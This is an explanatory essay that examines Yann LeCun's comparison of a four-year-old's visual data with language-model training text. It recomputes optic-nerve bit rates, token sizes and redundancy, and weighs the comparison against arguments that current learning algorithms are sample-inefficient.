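# Childhood sensory data versus text corpora as an argument about learning efficiency

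## What does the comparison say, and what is concluded from it?

The comparison of childhood sensory data with text corpora is an argument about how efficiently people and AI systems learn. It compares a four-year-old, who has spent about 16,000 waking hours looking at the world, with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learns from trillions of words of text. Measured in bytes, the two have received roughly the same amount of data. Measured in words, the model has received at least tens of thousands of times more. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, takes the byte count as a reason to think that text alone cannot lead to human-level AI. Other writers take the word count as a reason to think that today's learning algorithms are wasteful. The two arguments often appear together,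 sometimes in the same lecture, although they are hard to reconcile.

### The terms

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A byte is eight bits, enough to pick out one of 256 possibilities. A plain English letter takes one byte of computer memory, so "milk" takes four. Language models read and predict text in tokens rather than letters. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one splits into several.

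Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. Given the words "the cat sat on the", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text itself contains the right answer, so no human labels are needed. Learning to predict hidden or future parts of the data in this way is called self-supervised learning. In principle it works on any data. For example, a model can learn to fill in a hidden part of a picture or predict the next second of a video.

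Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the recipe in one line:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a piece of data from a source $\mathcal{D}$. A rule splits it into an input for the model $f_\theta$ and a target that the model has to predict. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss. Much of the debate about children and language models is about whether to blame disappointing results on the data source or on the rule and the loss.

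Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A teenager who can drive after twenty hours of practice is more sample-efficient at driving than a program that needs twenty thousand.

### The argument from bytes

The sensory-byte comparison compares the number of bytes that reach a child's brain through the senses with the number in a text training set. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) estimated that a child has received 50 times more data by the age of four than a language model gets from text. At that rate, a child overtakes the model within about 300 waking hours. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun (2026) gave nearly equal estimates of 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> for the text. He had revised his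 estimates of both the optic nerve and the text corpora between the two lectures.

Neither set of slides spells out the whole route from these totals to a conclusion about AI, but his interviews fill in the rest. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. The largest language models learn from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text, more than a person could read in 100,000 years.
2. By the age of four, a child has taken in at least as many bytes through the eyes alone.
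3. People and animals get most of what they know by watching the physical world and acting in it, not through language.
4. Human-level intelligence needs this knowledge, in the form of a world model: an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action.
5. Text does not carry enough of this knowledge for a learner to build such a model from it.
6. Therefore training on text alone will not produce human-level AI, and machines will have to learn from sensory data such as video.

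Premises 1 and 2 give the byte count. The remaining premises are claims about knowledge, and their link to the count is looser than LeCun suggests. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, his March 2024 conversation with the podcast host Lex Fridman, he presented premise 3 as if it followed from the byte count alone. It does not, because the count doesn't measure how much the child learns from those bytes. LeCun multiplies the number of nerve fibres by a data rate and by hours awake, so the total is the same whether the child spends those hours watching people cook or looking at a blank wall.

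Premise 3 also has support that doesn't depend on estimating how much data passes through the optic nerve. Cats plan complicated movements without language, and before they can talk, infants come to expect unsupported objects to fall. LeCun often uses examples of this kind.

The count can correct the false impression that a language model's training set contains more experience than any human could have. The text would take 170,000 years to read (400,000 in the later slides), but LeCun told Fridman that it is "really not that much data" compared with what comes in through the eyes. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that language models must already have encountered everything worth knowing.

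The history of the figures also suggests that the conclusion depends less on the count than the count's prominence in the lectures implies. Between the two lectures, the ratio of the child's data to the text fell from about 55 to about 1.2, but the conclusion did not change. The Brown slide is titled "Why Human-Level AI Requires Real-World Data". In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview, LeCun told Gamble, an investor in his company, that human-level AI from text alone is "just not going to happen". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he made the same case at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, again with about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes on each side.

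LeCun also makes his case without the byte count. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the limits of language models at length without mentioning the child's bytes. LeCun objects that nobody can predict every detail of the physical world, that a pure language model has no world model to plan with, and that experts cannot write training answers for every question a user might ask. He has a financial as well as a reputational stake in this view. His start-up AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

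### The argument from words

The rival argument begins with the word gap, the ratio of the words in a language model's training data to the words a child hears or reads. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates to between 100 million and a billion by the age of thirteen. If we take 100 million words as a round figure for a childhood, the 20 trillion words on LeCun's Brown slide equal 200,000 childhoods. A person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*.

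In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the strong conclusion that the problem must lie in how AI models learn, since people become generally intelligent on far less data. He estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and he calls the difference close to a million fold. (His figures give a ratio of anything from 50,000 upwards, and it reaches a million only near the top of the range.) He thinks that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether", meaning that their performance improves with data according to a different law. Patel treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, and doubts that AI developers have improved it much in the last few years. He thinks they have mostly added more and better data.

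One assumption behind this argument is that the child and the model reach the same level of performance, which sample efficiency requires by definition. They don't, because a frontier model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and some of its trillions of training tokens went into breadth that no child has. A fair test would fix one skill, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and measure how many words each learner needed to acquire it.

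The other assumption is that words are the child's only training data. Children also get sights, touch and conversation along with their words, and web text differs from the speech that parents address to them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats the gap between human and machine data as a difference in kind, but it treats every comparison of token counts as illustrative and accurate only to an order of magnitude.

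### Why the two arguments pull against each other

If the bytes from a child's eyes count as training data, a four-year-old has learned from about as much data as the largest language models, and children are not especially efficient learners. On the Harvard figures, the child has taken in fifty times as much data as the model. It would follow that language models do not need more data than people do, and that the criticism of them has to be about what text contains.

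If those bytes don't count, the child has learned from a hundred million words or so while the model has needed tens of trillions, and a complaint about the algorithm looks reasonable. But LeCun's comparison no longer holds, because the excluded bytes are nearly all of the child's data, and without them a four-year-old has not seen more data than a language model.

LeCun's Brown slides contain both ideas. The slide with the byte count also gives the figure of 400,000 years of reading, which expresses the word gap as reading time. In an earlier slide, LeCun asks why AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, need "enormous numbers of examples". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, go further and propose to measure intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is a standard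 of sample efficiency that Patel could accept.

This is not necessarily a contradiction. Total sample efficiency concerns the data a learner needs from the start of learning, while marginal sample efficiency concerns the further data a trained learner needs for a new skill. A child could be ordinary by the first measure and remarkable by the second. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing the task's data. On this reading, the 16,000 hours of looking give the child a good prior, which is why a teenager can later learn to drive in twenty hours. Goldfeder and colleagues hold a similar view. They think that fast adaptation requires strong assumptions about the world, and that self-supervised learning is a promising way to get them.

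Sensory experience could also explain part of the gap between the number of words children and language models need to learn language. A toddler who already knows what cups are and that things fall off tables only has to learn the words for them, while a model trained only on text has to learn about the objects and events from the text too.

Patel rejects this reply. He says that even counting all sixteen years of a teenager's physical experience, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. He does not show how he calculated that figure, which must depend heavily on how much data one assumes a year of visual experience contains.

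The two sides disagree about how many text tokens sensory data is equivalent to. Patel allows that the senses might bring a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. LeCun's 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, at the three bytes per token that he uses for text, come to about 37 trillion tokens by the age of four. The estimates differ by roughly a hundredfold or more, even though Patel's covers a longer period. Simply counting or ignoring the sensory bytes is therefore too crude. The comparison needs a conversion rate between a byte of vision and a byte of text, and nobody in this exchange has argued for a particular rate. Fridman objected to LeCun that language is already compressed, so each byte of it may hold far more than a byte of vision. Dupoux and colleagues, LeCun among them, observe that animals and people attend to only a subset of what reaches their senses,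 which is another reason to count sensory bytes for less.

Whatever the rate, it should apply to the visual data of both the child and the model. A comment on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that frontier models are trained on visual data too.

### Too little, the wrong kind, or badly used

People on both sides of the argument conflate three complaints about language models: that text contains too little information, that it contains the wrong information, and that prediction extracts too little from the data. These complaints have different remedies, and evidence for one complaint can be evidence against another.

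LeCun told Fridman that language is low in bandwidth and that "there's just not enough information there" to build a world model by predicting words. If quantity were the only problem, more data of any sort would help. The Harvard figures gave this argument about quantity some support, but the Brown figures give it none, because the amount of text has caught up with the amount of sensory data a child receives.

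LeCun's view of what language models do well has also changed in a way that weakens the argument from quantity. In his Harvard slides, he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things such models were not good for. He opened his Brown slides by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table, and he told Gamble that coding and mathematics are the two domains where language models work, since reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols. A simple shortage of information should hurt performance in every domain. Since AI can solve olympiad problems but cannot do household chores, the problem seems much more likely to be the kind of information than the amount.

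This second complaint, that text holds the wrong information, is the one premises 3 to 5 depend on. People seldom write down how a wet glass slips or how far a chair will tip, because readers already know. If the complaint is right, more text of the usual sort would help very little, and a different source of data is needed. LeCun told Fridman that a simulated environment might do in place of the real world, so long as it is richer than language.

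Patel and LeCun both complain about how much models extract from data, and blame the learning rule and the loss rather than the data itself, but they are talking about different data. Patel thinks that current training gets too little out of text. LeCun doesn't seem to agree, since he told Manyika that he was surprised how well simple prediction works on text. He objects to using it on video. A language model can assign a probability to every token in a finite list, but nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames. When a camera pans across a room, no model can work out the pattern of the carpet before it comes into view. A system that has to guess every pixel anyway produces a blurry average and uses resources on details that nobody could predict. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract summary of the scene and predicts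 only that summary, so it can leave out details like the carpet's pattern.

To test the complaints separately, experiments must vary the data and the training method independently, and few results in the public argument do so. LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study at the end of October 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, it found that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This is evidence against making models larger as the solution, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the data and how much from the method. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models that learn from the speech individual children hear, suggests that the gap probably has several causes, including architecture, training and the nature of the data.

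LeCun's career is some evidence that sensory data alone would not be enough. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for more than fifteen years and had essentially failed for the first ten, because his systems were trying to predict pixels. A lack of video cannot have been the cause, since according to his slides, YouTube users upload 16,000 hours of it every thirty minutes, as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

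## Is the arithmetic right?

LeCun's multiplication is correct in both versions of the sensory-byte comparison, so any error has to be in the numbers he multiplies. The calculation has two halves:

$$\text{child's bytes} = \text{waking seconds} \times \text{nerve fibres} \times \text{bytes per fibre per second}$$

$$\text{text bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per token}$$

In early 2024, LeCun assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. He multiplied this by the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, and by 10 bytes per second for each fibre. The product is 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. On the text side, 10<sup>13</sup> tokens at 2 bytes each make 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. The child is ahead by a factor of 57.6, which his slides round down to 50. By the time of his Brown lecture in 2026, LeCun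 had changed three of the five inputs:

| Input | 2024 | 2026 | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 | none |
| Optic-nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million | none |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 | divides it by 10 |
| Tokens of text | 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | divides it by 3 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | divides it by 1.5 |
| Child's bytes ÷ text bytes | 57.6 | 1.28 | divides it by 45 |

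On a logarithmic scale, the lower rate per fibre accounts for about 60% of the fall in the ratio, the larger training set for 29% and the extra byte per token for 11%. If LeCun had updated only the text figures, the child would still have received 13 times as much data as the text corpus contains.

With the new inputs, the child also overtakes the model later, at age three, after 12,500 waking hours instead of about 300.

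LeCun (2025) had already made the revision before the Brown lecture. He used the lower rate and the larger training set in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides for a seminar at New York University on 10 September 2025. The slides say that reading the text at 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would take 450,000 years, but it would take about 300,000. The larger number is correct for eight hours a day. The Brown figure of 400,000 years at nine hours a day is right.

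### Hours, fibres and the other senses

LeCun told Fridman that the figure of 16,000 hours comes from developmental psychologists. It equals 11 waking hours a day, leaving 13 for sleep, which is a believable average for babies and toddlers who nap. An error of two hours a day would change the total by less than a fifth. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a blog post that checks several claims from the interview, instead uses 16 waking hours a day, which is typical of an adult and raises the child's total by almost half.

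The figure of 2 million fibres is also right for both eyes together. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's spontaneous activity, puts about a million in each optic nerve. Speaking of "the optic nerve" as if there were only one causes some confusion. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun as giving it a bandwidth of "about one megabyte per second, give or take", which is the figure for one eye at the new rate. Over 16,000 hours that comes to 5.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10<sup>14</sup>. Without the rounding, the child's total is only 64% of the total his slides give for the language model.

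The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second eye arguably adds little. Samuel Knoche's LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* counts a pair of eyes as 1.2 eyes, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. Applied to LeCun's 2026 total, it lowers the child's data to 6.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes and puts the text ahead. But web text is repetitive too, so a raw count of bytes should either include the second eye in full or also remove duplicated text.

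LeCun's totals count only sight. According to another passage in the *Highlights*, he thinks touch has a similar bandwidth to vision and hearing somewhat less. If so, the child's total would nearly triple. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on Knoche's post, believes that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he did not double-check the figure. Knoche suggests that the other senses might double the total. None of them derives his estimate, and the differences between them matter a good deal because the current ratio is so close to 1.

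### How much a nerve fibre carries

The rate per fibre caused most of the fall, and it is the hardest input to check. LeCun gives no source for either value on his slides. The measurement others have used to test them comes from guinea pigs. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) reports recordings from retinal ganglion cells, the neurons whose long fibres form the optic nerve. These cells signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all about the same size, so their timing carries the information.

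The researchers projected films onto the retina. The films imitated four kinds of natural motion: quick jumps of gaze, the flow of a scene past a moving animal, moving objects, and the tiny drifts of an eye fixed on one spot. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and they showed it 60 to 100 times. They then divided each cell's output into 5-millisecond steps and noted whether each contained a spike.

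Koch and colleagues could separate signal from noise because they showed each film more than once. A cell that fires in many different patterns during a film could be conveying a lot of information, but if the patterns also differ from one showing to the next, part of that variety is noise. They subtracted the variety between showings from the total variety to get the information about the film, which was 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on the type of cell. The type of cell mattered more than the kind of motion in the film.

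To get from single cells to a whole nerve, they needed to know how many cells of each type there are:

1. A guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres.
2. About 6,000 of these belong to "brisk-transient" cells, which fire in short, fast bursts. At 13 bits per second each, they send 78,000 bits per second.
3. The researchers estimated the numbers for four other groups from how large an area each cell covers and how much neighbouring cells overlap.
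4. That left 30% of the fibres. They assigned these 9 bits per second, the average of 18 recorded cells that they could not classify by type.
5. The sum for the whole nerve is about 875,000 bits per second, or 8.75 bits per fibre.

A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, ten times as many as a guinea pig's. At the guinea pig's average rate per cell, they would send 8.75 million bits per second, or about 1.1 bytes per second through each optic nerve fibre. With that value in place of LeCun's 1 byte per second, the child's total is 1.26 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, 1.4 times his 2026 figure for text.

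LeCun's current rate therefore agrees with the measurement, and his old one was about nine times too high. He has not explained the change, but he may have mistaken 10 bits for 10 bytes at some point. *Highlights* pointed out the discrepancy soon after the Fridman interview, comparing his 20 megabytes per second with an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both.

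One might defend the old figure as the most that the nerve could carry, rather than what it does carry. Koch and colleagues give a formula for that maximum. A cell that fires on average $R$ times a second, in time steps of length $\Delta t$, has a coding capacity of

$$C(R,\Delta t)=\frac{-R\Delta t\,\log_2(R\Delta t)-(1-R\Delta t)\,\log_2(1-R\Delta t)}{\Delta t}$$

bits per second, which it reaches only if its spikes are independent of one another and free of noise. Ten bytes are 80 bits. With steps of 5 milliseconds, a capacity of 80 bits per second requires about 16 spikes a second. The main types of cell in the study averaged between 3 and 8, with capacities of roughly 20 to 40 bits. So 10 bytes per second is too much even for a noiseless nerve at these firing rates, and the real cells used less than a third of their capacity.

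The weak point of the lower figure is its extrapolation from guinea pigs to people. Koch and colleagues did not record from human cells, and their estimate assumes that human ganglion cells average the same rate, whatever their mix of types. They also added up the fibres as though each carried independent information. They acknowledge that signals from neighbouring cells partly overlap, so the nerve probably carries less information about the scene than the sum.

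Other studies have measured different rates. *Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells*, an earlier study by members of the same group, found 21 bits per second for brisk guinea-pig cells and 13 for sluggish ones. Koch and colleagues think their rates were lower at least partly because natural films are more predictable than the random flicker used in earlier experiments. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports only about 2 to 3 bits per second for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots. The rate seems to depend on both the animal and what it is looking at, and a child looks at many things besides natural films.

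*The restless brain* gives a still lower estimate of a million bits per second for everything leaving the retina, or 1 bit per second per fibre. At that rate, two eyes supply 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes in four years, about a sixth of the text. The article presents this as a round figure in a general argument about compression. Koch and colleagues' figure is the better one to use because they show how they got it, but it is uncertain by at least a factor of a few in either direction.

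### Where along the visual pathway to count

The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts data at the retina's 130 million light-sensitive cells instead of at the optic nerve. If each cell produces 10 bits per second, together they produce 162.5 megabytes every second and 153 petabytes (about 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bytes) in thirty years, nights included. At the same rate, the total over a four-year-old's waking hours is 9.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, roughly a hundred times LeCun's figure for text.

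A commenter on the post objected that the retina discards nearly all of this before it reaches the optic nerve, so the brain never has a chance to learn from it. This is a good reason to measure at the optic nerve, but also a reason to measure further in, because the compression continues. *The restless brain* estimates that only 10,000 bits per second reach the input layer of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. That would be 72 gigabytes in four years. LeCun calculated his 10<sup>15</sup> bytes for the optic nerve, but described them to Fridman as the information that has reached the child's visual cortex. If this low estimate is anywhere near right, that description is wrong by a factor of thousands.

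### How big are the training sets?

The 2024 calculation also had an error on the text side, which overstated the model's training data. Earlier in the same Harvard lecture, LeCun said large language models were trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, but he used 10 trillion for the comparison with the child. The *Highlights* post cites 2.4 trillion for Meta's Llama 2 and 3.6 trillion for Google's PaLM 2, which are closer to the lower range. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens did exist, so 10 trillion was not an absurd figure for what a developer could collect.

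With 2 trillion tokens and the corrected nerve rate, the ratio for early 2024 would have been 29. The two errors partly cancelled, and the child had received far more data than typical models of the time. On the slides, most of the fall to 1.28 comes from correcting the nerve rate, but with better inputs for 2024, nearly all of it would have come from the growth of training sets, which increased about fifteenfold in two years.

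For more recent models with downloadable weights, Knoche lists training sets of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. LeCun's 30 trillion is well within this range. At his 3 bytes per token, these training sets range from 44 to 120 terabytes (a terabyte is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes). A four-year-old's 115 terabytes is 2.6 times DeepSeek-V3's total but slightly less than Llama 4 Scout's. If the largest closed models have trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is within the range Patel suggests, the child has about 40% as much data.

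Retellings are often unclear about what the text total refers to. The Next Web describes LeCun's 10<sup>14</sup> bytes as all the text on the internet, but his slides present it as the training data of a typical language model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, repeats an earlier version of the argument in which 10<sup>13</sup> tokens are nearly all the good public text. Training sets have since become three or four times larger. The formula in Le's post is also wrong. It multiplies the tokens by both 0.75 words per token and 2 bytes per token, so the units are wrong, and gets 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. Compared with the child's 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, this would be a ratio of 100, but the post gives 50.

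### Why a token has no fixed number of bytes

A computer stores a token as a number, its position in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes are enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 needs at least 17 bits per token, which usually means 3 bytes because computers usually work in whole bytes. This justifies LeCun's move from 2 bytes per token to 3, but the extra byte adds no content to the text.

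Storing the text as ordinary characters, at one byte each, would take about 4 bytes per token, because a token averages about four characters. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens come to 60, 90 or 120 terabytes at 2, 3 or 4 bytes per token. The child's data is 1.9, 1.3 or 0.96 times as large, respectively, so which dataset is larger depends on how the text is stored.

The comparison counts bytes differently for the eye and the text. Koch and colleagues measured the information in the eye's signal after removing noise, while LeCun counts the storage space the text takes up. If we count storage for the eye too, with one bit for every 5-millisecond step whether or not there is a spike, each fibre produces 200 bits, or 25 bytes, per second. Two million fibres then produce 2.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes in four years, which puts the child ahead again, by a factor of 32. Nobody in the debate proposes this,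 but it follows the same rule that gives a token 3 bytes. The alternative is to measure the information in both streams, which requires estimating how predictable each one is.

### What the corrections add up to

In the appendix to his post, Knoche corrects LeCun's 2024 figures, apparently unaware that LeCun had already lowered them. He uses 10 bits per fibre per second, based on the guinea-pig study that Byrnes pointed him to. He counts a million fibres per eye, applies his factor of 1.2 for the second eye, and extends the period to age twelve. This gives 300 terabytes of visual data. For text, he takes 40 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 80 terabytes. The child therefore receives about 4 times as much data as the text contains, whereas LeCun's old inputs would have given a ratio of about 170.

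Those two ratios assume different amounts of waking time. For the ratio of 170, Knoche tripled LeCun's four-year total, but for the corrected ratio he rounded the waking time up by about 16% because older children sleep less. If both used LeCun's waking time, the corrected ratio would be 3.2.

At age four, Knoche's inputs give 86 terabytes of vision against 80 of text, so the child's lead nearly vanishes. The old eye figure against the same 80 terabytes would give 14. The table sets these results beside the other choices, always for a four-year-old with 16,000 waking hours:

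| Choice of inputs | Child (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 58 |
| Corrected nerve rate, 2 trillion tokens at 2 bytes | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 29 |
| LeCun, 2026 | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.3 |
| The same, with text stored as letters | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.96 |
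| Knoche, recomputed for age four | 8.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 8.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.1 |
| 1 bit per fibre, from *The restless brain* | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.16 |
| Light-sensitive cells instead of the nerve | 9.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 104 |

Some of this spread reflects disagreement about facts, such as how much information a human nerve fibre carries, how long small children are awake, and how many tokens a particular model was trained on, which its developer may not disclose. The rate per fibre is by far the most uncertain of these, and recordings from human retinas would narrow it down.

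No measurement can settle the remaining choices, which are whether to count at the retina or the optic nerve, how many bytes to allow per token, and which model should represent language models in general. The child's age is also a choice. On Knoche's inputs, the child's data roughly equals the text at age four and far exceeds it by twelve. LeCun says in his slides that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but the ratio is so close to 1 that the answer depends on these choices. It is safer to say that the two amounts are of the same order of magnitude if one counts at the optic nerve, uses the guinea-pig rate and compares the child with a recent model.

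## How much of what a child sees is usable information?

At the rate LeCun currently uses, a child takes in 7.2 billion bytes an hour, the size of 2.4 billion tokens of text, whether facing a blank wall or sitting in a busy kitchen. But the child learns almost everything there is to know about the wall in the first minute, so the other 59 minutes add almost nothing new.

Information theory makes this precise with the idea of entropy, the average number of bits per symbol that remain after one removes everything predictable. If the symbols are independent of one another and symbol $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

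$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a good code can record a long run of tosses in less than half the space. The space saved is redundancy, the predictable part of the stream. A child looking at a wall for an hour is an extreme case. If the view did not change, a computer could store one second of it with an instruction to repeat that second 3,600 times, and the number 3,600 takes only 12 bits.

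Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, apply similar reasoning to the brain. They argue that it can encode predictable input using almost none of its capacity, so the information it processes from moment to moment comes from what it did not predict.

Unpredictability is also a poor measure of how much a child can learn from what they see. Television static is almost entirely unpredictable, because no frame helps to predict the next one. A child would learn almost nothing from an hour of it, even though a computer could barely compress it.

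### Redundancy as an objection and as a resource

The essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) rejects the sensory-byte comparison in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He calls the raw bit rate of the senses meaningless because most of the input is redundant, as predictable as the view of someone sitting in a room staring at a screen. He adds that attempts to measure the content of images, video or sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a thousand tokens, and that small models learn such data easily. In text-to-image systems, the part that processes the text is often far larger than the part that generates the image.

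The evidence from small models is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that a small model can generate convincing pictures. LeCun's argument is about predicting what happens when, for example, someone nudges a glass, and a model can generate convincing pictures without being able to predict that.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, estimates that the visual system takes in less than 1 megabyte of real information per second, or at most 5.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes over 16,000 hours. LeCun's 2024 rate was 20 times Chollet's ceiling, but LeCun has since lowered it to twice that ceiling, so the two now differ much less on quantity.

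LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, and he is right about how the method works. A model can fill in the hidden half of a picture only if the visible half holds clues to it, so it can learn nothing from static. A child's view is predictable largely because objects persist, near things hide far ones and unsupported cups fall, and these facts are worth learning. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow made a similar point in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. Some redundancy is obvious, such as the unequal frequencies of different symbols, but Barlow thought that redundancy that is hidden and hard to discover could be a source of important knowledge about the environment.

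LeCun also worked on Barlow Twins (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021), a training method inspired by Barlow's ideas. It runs two distorted copies of each image through a pair of identical networks. Training makes the two outputs more alike and reduces duplication among the numbers within each output. The method therefore uses the redundancy between the copies to produce a summary of what they share, with as little redundancy as possible within the summary itself.

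But not every redundant byte is valuable. A child who sees a hundred different things fall in different rooms can separate the general rule from the details of each case, and so learns more than a child who sees one recording of a falling cup a hundred times, even though the recording is more redundant. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory: learning works best at an intermediate level of redundancy, with a loss of structure below it and collapse above it.

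Some repetition helps, because an imperfect learner misses things the first time. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a blog post that defends the child's byte count, points out that models improve when they train on the same data several times with small alterations. Still, the benefit must shrink with each pass. Branwen notes that children will watch the same YouTube video hundreds of times, and under LeCun's method the hundredth viewing adds as many bytes as the first. LeCun's reply is a good argument for vision as something to learn from, but it does little to justify the byte count.

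The defence that the data is repetitive also applies to text. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* observes that people write about the same politics, sports and diets day after day.

### Applying one standard to both sides

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English has an entropy of about 1 bit per character. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 paper by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, still uses this figure. At that rate, a token of about four characters holds about 4 bits, a sixth of the 24 bits that LeCun allows for it, and the 30 trillion tokens on his Brown slide hold about 15 terabytes of information rather than 90. Even this is probably too high for a web corpus, because Shannon's estimate accounts only for what a reader can predict from the preceding text, and not for repetition across documents, such as a hundred websites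 carrying the same news story.

The retina compresses visual information before it leaves the eye. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a type of light-sensitive cell, can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion bits per second for the 6 million cones in an eye. The million fibres leaving the eye can carry at most 100 million bits per second, so the circuits in between must compress the signal at least tenfold.

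The retina's circuits work on what is in front of the eye at that moment. They can use the fact that neighbouring points on a wall have the same colour, but not that the child saw the same wall yesterday. A child sees the same few rooms and faces every day for years, and all that repetition passes through the optic nerve.

How redundant the signal is over a whole childhood is anybody's guess. Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect predictor with a perfect memory could work out 90% of it from the rest:

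| What one compresses | Child (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.3 |
| Only the text | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 7.7 |
| Only the child's data | 1.15 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.13 |
| Both | 1.15 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.77 |

Compressing only the text can put the child ahead by a factor of about eight, and compressing only the visual data can put the child behind by about the same factor. Comparing Chollet's limit on visual information with LeCun's figure for uncompressed text has the second problem. With both sides compressed, the child stays ahead only if less than 87% of the optic nerve's signal is redundant.

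Ordinary video gives a rough idea of whether that is plausible. Streaming in high definition takes about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). Over 16,000 hours this comes to 36 terabytes, more than twice the compressed text. But streaming software removes only the repetition within a short stretch of video, so it uses as many bits for a cartoon the child has seen a hundred times as for a new one. The true figure should therefore be lower, and could easily fall below 15 terabytes.

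### From bytes to tokens

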